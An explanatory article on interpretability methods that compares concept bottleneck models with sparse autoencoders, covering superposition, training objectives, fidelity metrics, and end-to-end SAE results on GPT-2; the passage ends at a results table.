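# Concept Bottlenecks and Sparse Autoencoders: How Task and Reconstruction Objectives Select Interpretable Features

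## What are concept bottlenecks and sparse autoencoders, and what is each trained to do?

Concept bottleneck models and sparse autoencoders are two methods for finding interpretable features in a neural network. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first predicts a fixed list of properties that people have named, such as "striped wing" or "bone spur", and then computes its final answer from those predictions alone. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works on an already trained network, without a list of properties. It learns a large collection of features and rebuilds the network's activations from only a few of them at a time. Researchers then look at what activates each feature and try to name it.

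CBMs come mostly from image classification, including medical imaging. The current wave of SAE work began with language models and later spread to images. The features each method learns depend on its training objective, and the two methods have different objectives. They might still learn the same features, but if they don't, a user who picks one method gives something up.

### Activations, directions and superposition

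A neural network processes an input in layers. For each input, a layer computes a list of numbers, one per neuron, called the layer's *activation*. A layer with 512 neurons therefore represents each input as a point in a 512-dimensional space. Most neurons don't stand for a single thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to Korean text, HTTP requests, English dialogue and academic citations. Such a neuron is called *polysemantic*.

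Researchers therefore look for features along *directions*, meaning particular mixtures of neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the picture that most SAE work relies on, in which each feature has its own direction in the activation space. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. This addition covers only the step from features to activation. The earlier computation that gets from pixels to a feature such as "striped wing" may be very complicated.

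Using directions also lets a layer store more features than it has neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) shows this with colours. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to store amounts of red, green and blue. It can represent red as the direction (1, 0), green as (−1/2, √3/2) and blue as (−1/2, −√3/2), spaced evenly around a circle. Three features now fit into two numbers, but different colours can produce the same activation. A dark red, with one third red and nothing else, lands on the point (1/3, 0). So does a salmon pink with full red and two thirds each of green and blue, because the green and blue cancel most of the red. If no colour mixes more than two of the three primaries, salmon never occurs and each point corresponds to exactly one colour.

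This arrangement, with more features than dimensions, is called *superposition*. It depends on features being *sparse*, meaning that only a few are present at once. Elhage and colleagues observed it in a tiny network that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored only the two most important. At 80% sparsity, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon, with some interference between neighbours.

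Whether large language models also use superposition is less settled than the idea's popularity suggests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still calls superposition in these models a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own, and SAEs can find readable features where there is no superposition. A successful SAE therefore does not prove the superposition hypothesis that motivated it.

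### The concept bottleneck model

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) gave the CBM its name and usual form, but the idea is older. Systems from 2009 for recognising faces and animals already predicted attributes first, but ordinary end-to-end networks soon became more accurate.

A CBM has two parts. The concept layer g takes an input x, say a photograph, and outputs one score per concept; each of these outputs is a *concept unit*. The label predictor f takes the scores and outputs the answer. The prediction is f(g(x)), so anything about the photograph that affects the answer has to pass through the concept units. To build one, Koh and colleagues take an ordinary image network, resize one of its layers to have as many neurons as there are concepts, and train it on examples that carry both an answer y and concept labels c. The loss has two terms:

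loss = task loss( f(g(x)), y ) + λ · Σⱼ concept loss( gⱼ(x), cⱼ )

In classification, both terms are cross-entropies, the standard penalty for giving the right class a low probability. For graded scores, they are squared errors. The weight λ sets how much the concept labels count. If λ is near zero, the result is an ordinary network with an unusually narrow layer. The task has almost no influence on what the concept units learn when λ is very large.

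There are three ways to run the training. *Joint* training minimises the whole sum at once, so errors in the final answer can change the concept units. *Sequential* training first fits the concept layer to the concept labels, then fits the label predictor to the concept layer's outputs. *Independent* training uses the same concept layer but fits the label predictor to the true concept labels, even though it will receive predicted ones in use.

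Koh and colleagues tested all of these on two tasks. The first was naming the species in 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird, with 112 yes-or-no attributes as concepts. The joint CBM got 19.9% wrong, against 17.5% for a standard network and about 24% for the sequential and independent versions. The second was grading arthritis in knee X-rays, with ten clinical measures as concepts. There the joint and sequential CBMs did slightly better than the standard network, with a typical error of 0.418 against 0.441 on a scale from 0 to 3. The knee result is less impressive because radiologists use those same measures to assign the grade, and a bottleneck loses little accuracy when the concepts include nearly everything the answer depends on.

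The raw concept annotations for the bird images were noisy, so the researchers took a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data are labeled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. A bird's concept labels therefore depend only on its species, even if the photograph doesn't show the relevant part.

The extra labelling lets a person correct the model's concepts before it makes its final prediction. If a radiologist sees that the supposed bone spur is an artefact, she can overwrite that one concept and the model will update the grade. In simulated corrections on the knee task, supplying the true value of two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent CBMs gained most when every concept was corrected, which makes sense because their label predictor was trained on true concepts. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*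 (2025) describes the same trade-off, in which independent training keeps concepts closest to their human meaning but tends to predict less accurately. Joint training is also the most prone to *leakage*, where concept units carry information about the answer that isn't part of the concepts they name. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) raised this problem early.

Concept labels are expensive, so much later work tries to do without them. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) lists where the newer models get their concepts. Post-hoc CBMs take directions from a concept bank, a ready-made collection built from a dataset such as Broden, which covers about 1,200 visual concepts. Label-free CBMs have a language model such as GPT-3 write a list of concepts, and turn each phrase into a direction with CLIP, a network trained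 on captioned images to give a picture and a fitting text similar vectors. CLIP-QDA uses the main axes of variation among CLIP's text vectors, and DN-CBM takes its concepts from an SAE. In the paper's notation, all of these methods set λ to zero. The concept directions come from an outside source, and training on the task labels adjusts only the classifier on top. Training doesn't check the concepts against human labels, so whether the unit called "striped wing" responds to striped wings depends on how good the bank or CLIP is.

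### The sparse autoencoder

SAEs descend from sparse coding, which researchers in the 1990s used to break natural images into small sets of basic patterns. According to *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), SAEs trained directly on images were finding edges by the early 2010s. In 2022, researchers at the company Conjecture published an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, in which an SAE recovered known features from artificial data. They also reported what they called incomplete observations on a small language model. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published full results on language models in September 2023, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken and colleagues published theirs in October.

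An SAE is a small network with one hidden layer. Its input is an activation h from the network under study, and its target is the same h:

z = ReLU( W·h + b )

ĥ = D·z + b′

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α · ‖z‖₁

The first line is the encoder. It computes one number for each *latent*, or entry of the hidden layer, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation by adding up directions, each scaled by its latent. The set of directions is the *dictionary*, and each direction is an *atom*. The loss adds the squared error of the rebuilt activation to a penalty on the total size of the latents, and it uses no labels. Dictionaries usually have far more atoms than the layer has neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 atoms on a 512-neuron layer and closely studied one with 4,096.

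In the colour example, a dictionary made of the three colour arrows can rebuild the point (1/3, 0) as either dark red or salmon with zero squared error. The penalty is proportional to 1/3 for dark red and 7/3 for salmon, so the loss favours dark red. If the colour was actually salmon, the SAE is wrong, and its loss doesn't reflect the mistake.

Researchers would like to limit *L0*, the average number of latents active per input, where lower means sparser. But L0 gives training no useful gradient, because changing a latent slightly almost never changes whether it is zero. The formula therefore uses the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' sizes, which does have a useful gradient. An SAE could reduce this penalty without becoming sparser by shrinking all its latents and lengthening its atoms to compensate, so researchers usually fix every atom at length one. The L1 penalty also pulls all active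 latents towards zero, including those that should be large.

Most of the newer versions are attempts to get round this:

- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, brought to large language models, keeps the k largest latents for each input and zeroes the rest. It needs no L1 penalty, and the researcher chooses L0 directly.
- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applies the same budget to a whole batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. In their tests some inputs used a single latent and others more than 80.
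- JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. Values below it become zero and values above it pass through unchanged. Its loss penalises L0 itself, with an approximate slope in place of the missing one.
- Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones. The first group of latents has to rebuild the activation alone, then a larger group containing it, and so on, which pushes broad features into the early groups.

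Matryoshka training changes which features the objective rewards, because a latent has to be useful in more than one dictionary. The other changes mostly improve reconstruction for the same number of active latents. All of these versions are still trained to reconstruct the activation.

In large SAEs, many latents die during training, meaning that they stop firing altogether. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures. Better initialisation and an extra loss term for dead latents reduced this to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4 activations.

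### Three training signals

A loss can reward three things that discussions of these methods often conflate: reconstructing an activation, matching concept labels that record a person's judgement that a concept is present, and either predicting the right answer to a task or preserving the network's own output. The last two targets differ when the network makes mistakes, but a loss based on either rewards features for their effect on the answer.

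| Method | Rebuild activations | Match concept labels | Predict the task or preserve the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | yes, with a sparsity limit | no | no |
| Joint CBM | no | yes | yes, throughout |
| Sequential or independent CBM | no | yes, in the concept layer | label predictor only |
| CBM with concepts from a bank, a language model or CLIP | no | not in its own training | classifier only |
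| Linear probe | no | yes | no |

The table suggests that the usual contrast between task and reconstruction is a bit too simple. In a sequential or independent CBM, a person chooses the concepts, perhaps with the task in mind, and the concept units are trained on concept labels, not on the task objective. The task objective shapes the features only in joint training. Bricken and colleagues note that their SAE training does not use a feature's effects on the network's output. They consider this an advantage because those effects can then serve as an independent check. Some later SAEs are trained on the output, which rules out that check.

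The *linear probe* in the last row is a linear classifier trained to predict one labelled concept from the activations of a frozen network. Koh and colleagues compared probes on their standard networks with the concept units of their CBMs. On birds, the probes got about 9% of concept labels wrong, against 3% for the CBMs. On knees, the typical error was 0.68 for the probes and 0.53 for the CBMs. The gap is probably because CBM training can change the *backbone*, the network underneath, while probe training leaves it fixed. The labels don't explain the gap, since both methods learned from them. In the colour example, salmon and dark red map to the same point, so no probe can separate them however many labels it gets, but retraining the network could move them apart.

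### A new predictor or a description of an old one

A concept bottleneck model usually makes the predictions itself, while a sparse autoencoder describes an existing model, which works the same way whether or not anyone trains an autoencoder on it. This difference complicates every comparison between the two.

An accurate concept unit for wing colour therefore shows that a network can detect wing colour when trained to, but not that the original bird classifier ever did. An SAE latent that fires on red wings is evidence about the original classifier, but weaker evidence than it looks, since the latent may reflect a pattern in the activations that the classifier never uses. When a CBM's concepts are poor, its predictions can get worse, which harms its users. A poor SAE leaves the network's predictions unchanged and only misleads people who use it to interpret the network, unless someone edits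 the network based on that interpretation.

Like SAEs, post-hoc CBMs generally leave the backbone unchanged, but they put a new classifier on top, so the final prediction is no longer the original network's. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe the trade-off between CBMs and SAEs as one of coverage: a CBM is certain to include the concepts on its list but cannot find any others, while an SAE can find concepts nobody thought of but may miss the one its user wanted.

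### Fidelity and interpretability

*Reconstruction fidelity* is how closely the rebuilt activations match the originals. Gao and colleagues report it as the squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average activation. *Functional fidelity* is how well the network keeps its original behaviour when the rebuilt activations replace the originals. To measure it, researchers swap in the rebuilt activations at one layer, run the later layers as usual, and check how much worse the predictions get.

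Larger SAEs usually reconstruct activations better and also do less damage to the model's predictions, but changing the method can improve one without the other. On Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU at every sparsity they tried, but did less damage to the model's predictions only at the sparsest setting, with 16 active latents.

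Functional fidelity also depends heavily on the metric. When Gao and colleagues swapped the 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4, it scored 98.2% on a common scale where 0% means replacing the activation with zeros. Even a poor SAE scores well on this scale, because zeroing the activation damages the model so badly. By the measure Gao and colleagues prefer, GPT-4 with the SAE predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing budget.

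A CBM normally has no decoder, so reconstruction fidelity doesn't apply to it. The closest equivalent to functional fidelity is a comparison of its task accuracy with a standard network's. In the bird case, the CBM had 19.9% error and the standard network had 17.5%. This is a looser test, because two models can be equally accurate and still disagree about which photographs show a crow.

*Interpretability* here means the match between a feature and a concept that people have named. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They argue that researchers have to test for the match, because neither the SAE's design nor a low reconstruction error guarantees it. The definition makes interpretability measurable, but it favours CBMs, which train on the kind of label that the test uses. An SAE latent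 that tracks something real but unlabelled gets no credit. Elhage and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, the protein-folding system, which might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist yet understands. The labels are also not ground truth, as Rocchi and colleagues note, because they carry the choices, biases and limits of the people who made them.

For language models, where good concept labels are scarce, researchers often use another language model to judge how interpretable a latent is. The model reads passages where the latent fires, writes a description, and then uses that description to predict where the latent will fire in new text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This method is convenient, but a latent that responds to a mix of things can still score well if its description is accurate. Among the first five latents that Cunningham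 and colleagues list for one layer, the highest score, 0.57, went to a latent for the number 5 that also responds to personal names and some nouns. More worryingly, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that measures of SAE quality were broadly similar for trained language models and untrained models with random weights.

Matching latents to human labels can also mislead. A latent that responds to certain trees can correlate with "striped belly" because striped birds tend to sit in them. One concept can also split across several latents, such as one for stripes and one for bellies, so that neither matches well alone. A bigger dictionary has more latents, some of which will match a label by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score that an SAE with random weights gets from the same matching procedure.

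## Why would reconstruction pick different features from a task?

A reconstruction loss heavily penalises leaving out a feature that moves the activation a lot, even if the feature is irrelevant to the answer. A task loss depends only on the answer. This difference matters mainly when the dictionary is too small to hold every feature, because the two losses can then favour different ones.

### Two features and one atom

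Suppose activations contain two features, in directions at right angles. One is a nuisance feature of length 3, such as a bright background. The other has length 1 and determines the label, which is "yes" whenever this feature is present. Each feature is present in half the inputs, independently of the other. The SAE has a single atom and a bias, so it can reconstruct only one feature and must use the average for the other.

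If it drops the nuisance, it fills in 1.5 every time. The true value is 0 or 3, so the squared error is always 1.5², or 2.25. If it drops the label feature, it fills in 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25.

| Feature kept | Squared error | Variance explained | Best accuracy on the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | 0.25 | 90% | 50% |
| Label feature | 2.25 | 10% | 100% |

Training on reconstruction therefore keeps the nuisance feature, which explains 90% of the variance but predicts the label no better than chance. Training on the task instead keeps the other feature, giving perfect accuracy but very poor reconstruction. Reconstruction error rises steadily as the atom turns away from the nuisance, so pointing it between the two features doesn't help reconstruction.

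More data doesn't help either, since the two variances stay the same. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) proved a related result for linear models that rebuild an input from an altered copy of it. With enough data, a supervised model learns to ignore irrelevant features, but a reconstruction model does so only if the alterations resemble those features closely enough, however much data it has.

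If features are independent and at right angles, dropping one of length L that is present in a fraction p of inputs adds L² · p(1 − p) to the mean squared reconstruction error, so dropping a rare or short feature adds little error.

Real SAEs have thousands of atoms, but the sparsity limit creates the same competition within a single input. Suppose the dictionary has an atom for each of the two features, but only one latent may be active at a time. On an input with both features, using the nuisance atom leaves a squared error of 1, and using the label atom leaves 9. Minimizing the error therefore selects the nuisance atom, and the label latent stays at zero on half of the inputs where its feature is present. Researchers have seen a version of this in GPT-2 and call it feature occlusion.

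### Large directions in real networks

*Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) tested whether the directions that hold most of the pixel variance in photographs are also useful for classifying them. On Tiny ImageNet, a standard set of small photographs, a classifier trained only on the directions that hold the top 90% of the variance reached 45% accuracy. A classifier trained on the lowest-variance directions, which hold only about 20% of the variance, reached 55%. The two sets of directions overlap a little. Backgrounds seem to be a large part of the problem, because on datasets without them the highest-variance directions were also good for classification.

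Variance is even more lopsided in language models. At certain tokens, a few coordinates of the activation take enormous values, which researchers call massive activations. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined ten language models and found that a single direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. Their SAEs on one of these models, Qwen-2.5-7B, missed 33% of the variance outside that direction but still explained 99.96% of the total, because so little of the variance lies outside it.

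The dominant direction also used up most of the sparsity budget on tokens with massive activations. In three of the models, about 63 of the SAE's 64 active latents on these tokens had atoms that pointed at least slightly along it. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back to the output afterwards, the error on everything else fell by 33.9% in Qwen but by only 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models they tested. Among these models, then, crowding out explains much of the missing variance only in Qwen.

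The network's later layers also depend on this direction, because it helps create attention sinks, positions that the model attends to when no other position is more useful. Someone studying what a passage is about can still ignore this direction.

One remedy is to rescale the activations so that every direction has the same variance, a step called whitening. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained SAEs on whitened activations from two small language models, but their loss still measured error on the original scale. Explained variance fell by about 5%, but the accuracy of probes that read only one latent rose from about 0.76 to 0.81. This fits the worked example, in which giving up some explained variance makes room for a smaller feature that a labelled task needs. However, whitening amplifies every weak direction, including those that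 contain only noise, so it is an imprecise way to find the useful ones.

### Preserving readouts instead of distances

A more targeted approach penalises the SAE for losing information that a linear classifier could have used. Deshpande (2026) works out what such a penalty would do in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*. The "decoder" in the title is a *readout*, essentially a linear probe for any target, not the SAE's own decoder.

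Let X be a table of activations with one row for each of n inputs, and let y be a list of n target values, such as 1 for birds with striped wings and 0 for the rest. Ridge regression fits a linear readout from X to y while penalising large weights, with a strength λ. Its predictions are K_X·y, where

K_X = X (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹ Xᵀ

This matrix is the *ridge-prediction operator*. It converts any list of targets into the predictions that the best ridge readout would make from X. The reconstructed activations X̂ have their own operator, and the difference between the two sets of predictions is the readout distortion for that target:

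distortion(y) = ‖K_X·y − K_X̂·y‖²

Deshpande proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and the same L0 but distort different readouts. The proof uses two inputs with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first reconstruction changes the first input's activations to (1.5, 0), and the second changes the second input's to (0, 1.5). Both have a total squared error of 0.25 and use one latent per input. Suppose a readout should output 1 for the first input and 0 for the second, with λ = 0.5. Fitted to the original activations, it predicts 0.50 for the first input. Fitted to the second reconstruction, it still predicts 0.50, but fitted to the first, it predicts 0.69. The effect is reversed for a readout of the second input, so neither reconstruction is better overall, and squared error can't distinguish them.

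The next result concerns which directions get dropped. To make the problem solvable, Deshpande replaces the SAE with any reconstruction that uses at most r directions, without a sparsity limit. If s is the variance along a direction, leaving it out costs s in squared error. If all targets count equally, leaving it out costs this much in readout distortion:

(s / (s + λ))²

This penalty for dropping a direction approaches 1 as s grows, because making the direction larger adds almost nothing once it is easy to read. In the worked example with λ = 0.1, the penalty is (2.25/2.35)², or about 0.92, for dropping the nuisance and (0.25/0.35)², or about 0.51, for dropping the label feature. The nuisance therefore counts about 1.8 times as much as the label feature, compared with nine times under squared error.

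That is a much closer contest, but the nuisance still wins. It has to, because the new cost also rises with variance. Switching from squared error to readouts doesn't change the order in which this simplified system drops directions, as long as every target counts equally. Changing the order requires someone to say which targets matter. If ω is the weight on the targets along each direction, direction j displaces direction i when

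ω_j · (s_j / (s_j + λ))² > ω_i · (s_i / (s_i + λ))²

In the example, the label feature displaces the nuisance once the label's weight exceeds about 1.8 times the nuisance's. A user who cares only about the label gives the nuisance no weight, so the objective selects the label feature by a wide margin.

The threshold of 1.8 depends on λ. With λ = 0.01 it falls to about 1.07, so a slight preference is enough. With λ = 1 it rises to about 12, which is worse for the label feature than the ratio of nine under squared error. In this example, saturation helps the label feature when λ is below 0.75, and it helps more as λ gets smaller.

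The reordering condition assumes that the task weights line up with the directions of variance, and it leaves out sparsity, overlapping atoms and the encoder. All of the results are about linear readouts refitted on the reconstructed activations, but the later layers of the original network aren't refitted. If an SAE rotated every activation in the same way, a refitted readout would work as well as before, while the network itself might produce nonsense. A decoder-preserving SAE therefore keeps the ordinary squared error in its loss and adds the readout distortion to it.

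### Decoder-preserving SAEs in practice

Deshpande first tested the idea on artificial data with more features than dimensions. The weaker features formed a protected group, and the loss gave extra weight to readouts of that group. Over ten runs, the median distortion on new targets from the protected group was 25.3% lower than with an ordinary SAE, and reconstruction was not measurably worse.

Two results make this weaker evidence for the theory. In a control, Deshpande scrambled the task weights so that they no longer matched the protected features. The correct weights gave 14.1% less distortion than the scrambled ones, which suggests that roughly half of the improvement did not depend on knowing the right tasks. Deshpande also varied the strength of the weights sixteenfold around the threshold from the simplified theory. The improvement stayed between 23.9% and 26.6%, with no sign of a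 sudden switch to the protected features.

The language-model experiment trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small, each SAE with 16,384 latents. Both SAEs in a pair had the same starting weights and training data, but only one had the extra readout term. That SAE had 10.6% to 11.4% lower readout distortion and very slightly lower squared error. SAEs with nearly the same reconstruction quality can therefore differ in which readouts they preserve. The gain varied across random targets, with 67% to 69% clearly improving and 9% to 10% clearly getting worse.

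These SAEs weighted all targets equally, so the experiment didn't test whether a user can steer an SAE on a real language model towards chosen tasks. Such steering was tested only on artificial data.

Better readouts also didn't consistently improve other results. When Deshpande put the reconstructed activations back into GPT-2, its predictions on ordinary text were slightly closer to the original model's than with the standard SAE. But accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower on a well-studied circuit task, where the model must complete a sentence like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. In a separate pair of SAEs on the small model Pythia-160M, probes limited to five latents did marginally worse across 60 families of concepts. A concept can become easier to read from the whole reconstruction without any single latent coming to represent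 it.

### When the backbone has learned the same task

In the worked example, the backbone produces a large feature that is unrelated to the label. A backbone trained on that label might have shrunk this nuisance feature. If its length falls below 1, reconstruction and the task both keep the label feature.

Balestriero and LeCun show that a linear reconstruction model and a linear supervised model, each with K directions, find the same solution if and only if the K strongest patterns of variation in the data are also the K strongest in the labels. The raw images they tested never met this condition exactly, but the activations of a trained classifier are more likely to.

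In the last layer, training can make the task and reconstruction objectives agree almost perfectly. When a classifier trains until its loss is close to zero, all inputs of a class converge on the same activation, the classes spread out evenly, and the classifier's weights line up with them. This pattern is called *neural collapse* (*Heads collapse, features stay*, 2025). *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (Wu and Mondelli, 2025) proves that, in a three-layer network, solutions with a small loss close to the end of training have almost no variation left within each class. The remaining variance then separates the classes, so an SAE that reconstructs it well also preserves the classifier's answer.

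This agreement covers the label but not necessarily the concepts behind it. If a bird classifier has collapsed completely, an SAE could rebuild every activation with one latent per species and only one latent active at a time. No "striped wing" latent would be necessary, because the sparsest description of a bird is its species. A CBM trained with concept labels would still have a unit for striped wings. Collapse also applies to the last layer late in training, whereas most of the language-model SAEs discussed here use middle layers.

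A feature can have low variance even when a network has learned it for its task. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify an easy-to-compute property of its input and a hard one, and got both right on every test example. In the layer just before the output, the easy property accounted for more than half of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. That ratio is close to the one in the worked example, but here neither feature is a nuisance. Whichever property the network learned first took up more of the variance, and training it on the hard property beforehand narrowed the gap. A method that selects features by variance on a tight budget would keep the easy property and might lose the hard one, although the network uses both.

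Training the backbone on the task therefore makes agreement more likely, especially near the output, but it doesn't make variance a reliable measure of importance.

### What reconstruction leaves undecided

In the cases so far, the two objectives selected different features because capacity was limited. Even with enough capacity, reconstruction does not always determine which features to use.

An SAE for the nuisance and label features above could have three atoms: one for each feature and one in the direction of their sum. It could then reconstruct an input containing both features with zero squared error in two ways. It can set the nuisance latent to 3 and the label latent to 1, or set the combined latent to √10, about 3.2, and leave the others at zero. The sparsity term favours the combined latent, which needs one active latent instead of two and has an L1 penalty of 3.2 instead of 4.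 If the SAE uses the combined latent, the label latent fires on only half of the inputs that contain the label feature. Concept labels for that feature would favour the separate latents without increasing the reconstruction error.

Statisticians call a problem like this *non-identifiable* because the data and the objective don't determine a single answer. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a classical condition for a unique answer when the dictionary is fixed. If each input may use at most m atoms, its code is unique as long as every set of 2m atoms is linearly independent. The three-atom dictionary meets this condition for m = 1 but not for m = 2, because four atoms can't be linearly independent in two dimensions.

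Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that even a perfectly stable dictionary may not determine which latents activate. For some dictionaries, any continuous encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. They also show that this problem nearly disappears when atoms that are active together are nearly orthogonal and atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations. In the three-atom example, the combined atom is almost parallel to the nuisance atom.

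In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained the same SAE 96 times on one layer of GPT-2, using different random starting weights each time. On average, a latent had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. Together, the latents that almost never reappeared still covered much the same region of the activation space in each run. The SAEs divided that region differently, and labels could settle which division to use. It is less clear how much this would help, because these unstable latents were mostly rare, often responded to fragments of words, and contributed little to reconstruction or prediction.

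Delisle and Tan's results are compatible with this finding. Across the whole dictionary in their GPT-2 SAEs, the more important latents were slightly more likely to reappear in another run. About 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no match in another run, but this exception comes from the roughly 1% of latents that rebuild the dominant direction.

Their fix, a penalty on the size of the latents, raised the share of the top 50 that matched across runs from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error outside the dominant direction changed by less than 1%. This is good evidence that a choice between features can have almost no effect on either measure. The penalty contained no concept labels, so the more consistent features weren't necessarily more meaningful. But labels might also be able to change the features this much with so little effect on sparsity and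 reconstruction.

The choice of features can greatly affect accuracy on a task. Balestriero and LeCun found autoencoders with the same reconstruction error whose accuracy on a ten-class image task ranged from 50% to almost 90%.

However, task labels have the same weakness. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. A network could learn a unit for each concept, or a unit for the absence of each concept, and give the same answers either way. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) generalizes this point. Correct predictions determine only the properties that all equally predictive representations share, and extra labels narrow the set of candidates. Class labels can also carry no information about a concept. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) points out that if every animal in a dataset is furry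 and four-legged, a model can't use the class labels to learn the two concepts separately.

Concept labels rule out the flipped units directly, and reconstruction can also help. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) counts the unintended solutions available to a concept-based model and treats reconstruction as one of the constraints on them, alongside concept labels and additional tasks.

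Learning good features seems to require both a good objective and a good constraint on them. In *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models on artificial robot videos with known underlying variables. They kept the constraint on the learned variables fixed and changed only the objective. The learned variables' average correlation with the true ones was 0.25 for ordinary reconstruction, 0.08 for filling in masked parts of the video, and 0.36 for a contrastive objective, in which the model picks the correct future from several candidates.

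## Does training on the model's output instead of its activations change the features?

Squared error favours large directions, and concept labels can correct this only where labels exist. Another option is to train an SAE to preserve the network's output. If the network gives the same answers when the reconstruction replaces the activation, then nothing the reconstruction left out was needed for those answers. In the one-atom example, a network that uses only the label feature would give the same answers without the nuisance, so this training would keep the label feature even though nobody had named it.

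### Training through the rest of the network

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs this way, mainly on GPT-2 small, and called them *end-to-end SAEs*. Each training step works as follows:

1. The language model reads a passage and gives every possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability. Call this list of probabilities p.
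2. At one chosen layer, the SAE encodes the activation h and rebuilds it as ĥ.
3. The later layers run again, starting from ĥ, and give a new list of probabilities p̂.
4. Training adjusts the SAE to bring p̂ closer to p. The language model's own weights stay frozen.

Braun and colleagues compared three losses, each with the usual penalty on the size of the latents z:

local: ‖h − ĥ‖² + α · ‖z‖₁

end-to-end: KL(p̂, p) + α · ‖z‖₁

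end-to-end plus downstream: KL(p̂, p) + α · ‖z‖₁ + (β/n) · Σₖ ‖hₖ − ĥₖ‖²

The local loss is the ordinary SAE loss. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. In the downstream term, hₖ is the original activation at a later layer k, ĥₖ is the activation there after the swap, n is the number of layers left, and β sets the term's weight.

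End-to-end SAEs are trained to match the model's own output rather than the correct next token, so they should reproduce the model's mistakes too. They preserve what the later layers compute from an activation, whereas decoder-preserving SAEs preserve linear readouts of it.

### Taking another route to the same answer

The plain end-to-end loss doesn't compare ĥ with h, so the SAE can pass later layers an activation quite different from the original as long as the model's output is right.

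Suppose the text is "The capital of France is", and that at layer 6 GPT-2 has represented the question but not yet retrieved the answer. An end-to-end SAE could learn a latent that fires on the question but whose atom points towards "Paris". The output would be correct, but the atom would represent an answer that the model normally retrieves in later layers, making their lookup unnecessary. The downstream term penalises this because the original activation at layer 7 would still contain the question and perhaps not yet the answer, so the early "Paris" would count as an error.

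Braun and colleagues found signs of such detours. With plain end-to-end training, activations at every later layer were much further from the originals than with a local SAE, even though the outputs matched about equally well. Adding the downstream term reduced the errors in later layers almost to the local SAE's level.

Part of the mismatch is just a difference in scale. Excluding the first token, the plain end-to-end SAE's reconstructions at layer 6 were on average 31% as long as the original activations, compared with 92% for the local SAE. GPT-2 rescales activations before each layer uses them, so shrinking them does less damage than it seems. However, the same SAEs still matched the original activations more closely when the researchers rescaled the activations before comparing them.

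The downstream term is a squared error, so it brings back some of the bias toward large directions, but at later layers. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that this term may lead the SAE to learn features that matter less to the output.

### Fewer latents for the same output

To compare the three kinds of training, Braun and colleagues picked SAEs at layer 6 that raised GPT-2's prediction loss by similar amounts. The loss is 3.139 without an SAE.

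| Training | Rise in loss | Latents active per token (L0) | Latents that ever fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.145 | 69.4 | 26,000 |
| End-to-end | 0.144 | 27.5 | 22,000 |
| End-to-end plus downstream | 0.125 | 36.8 | 15,000 |

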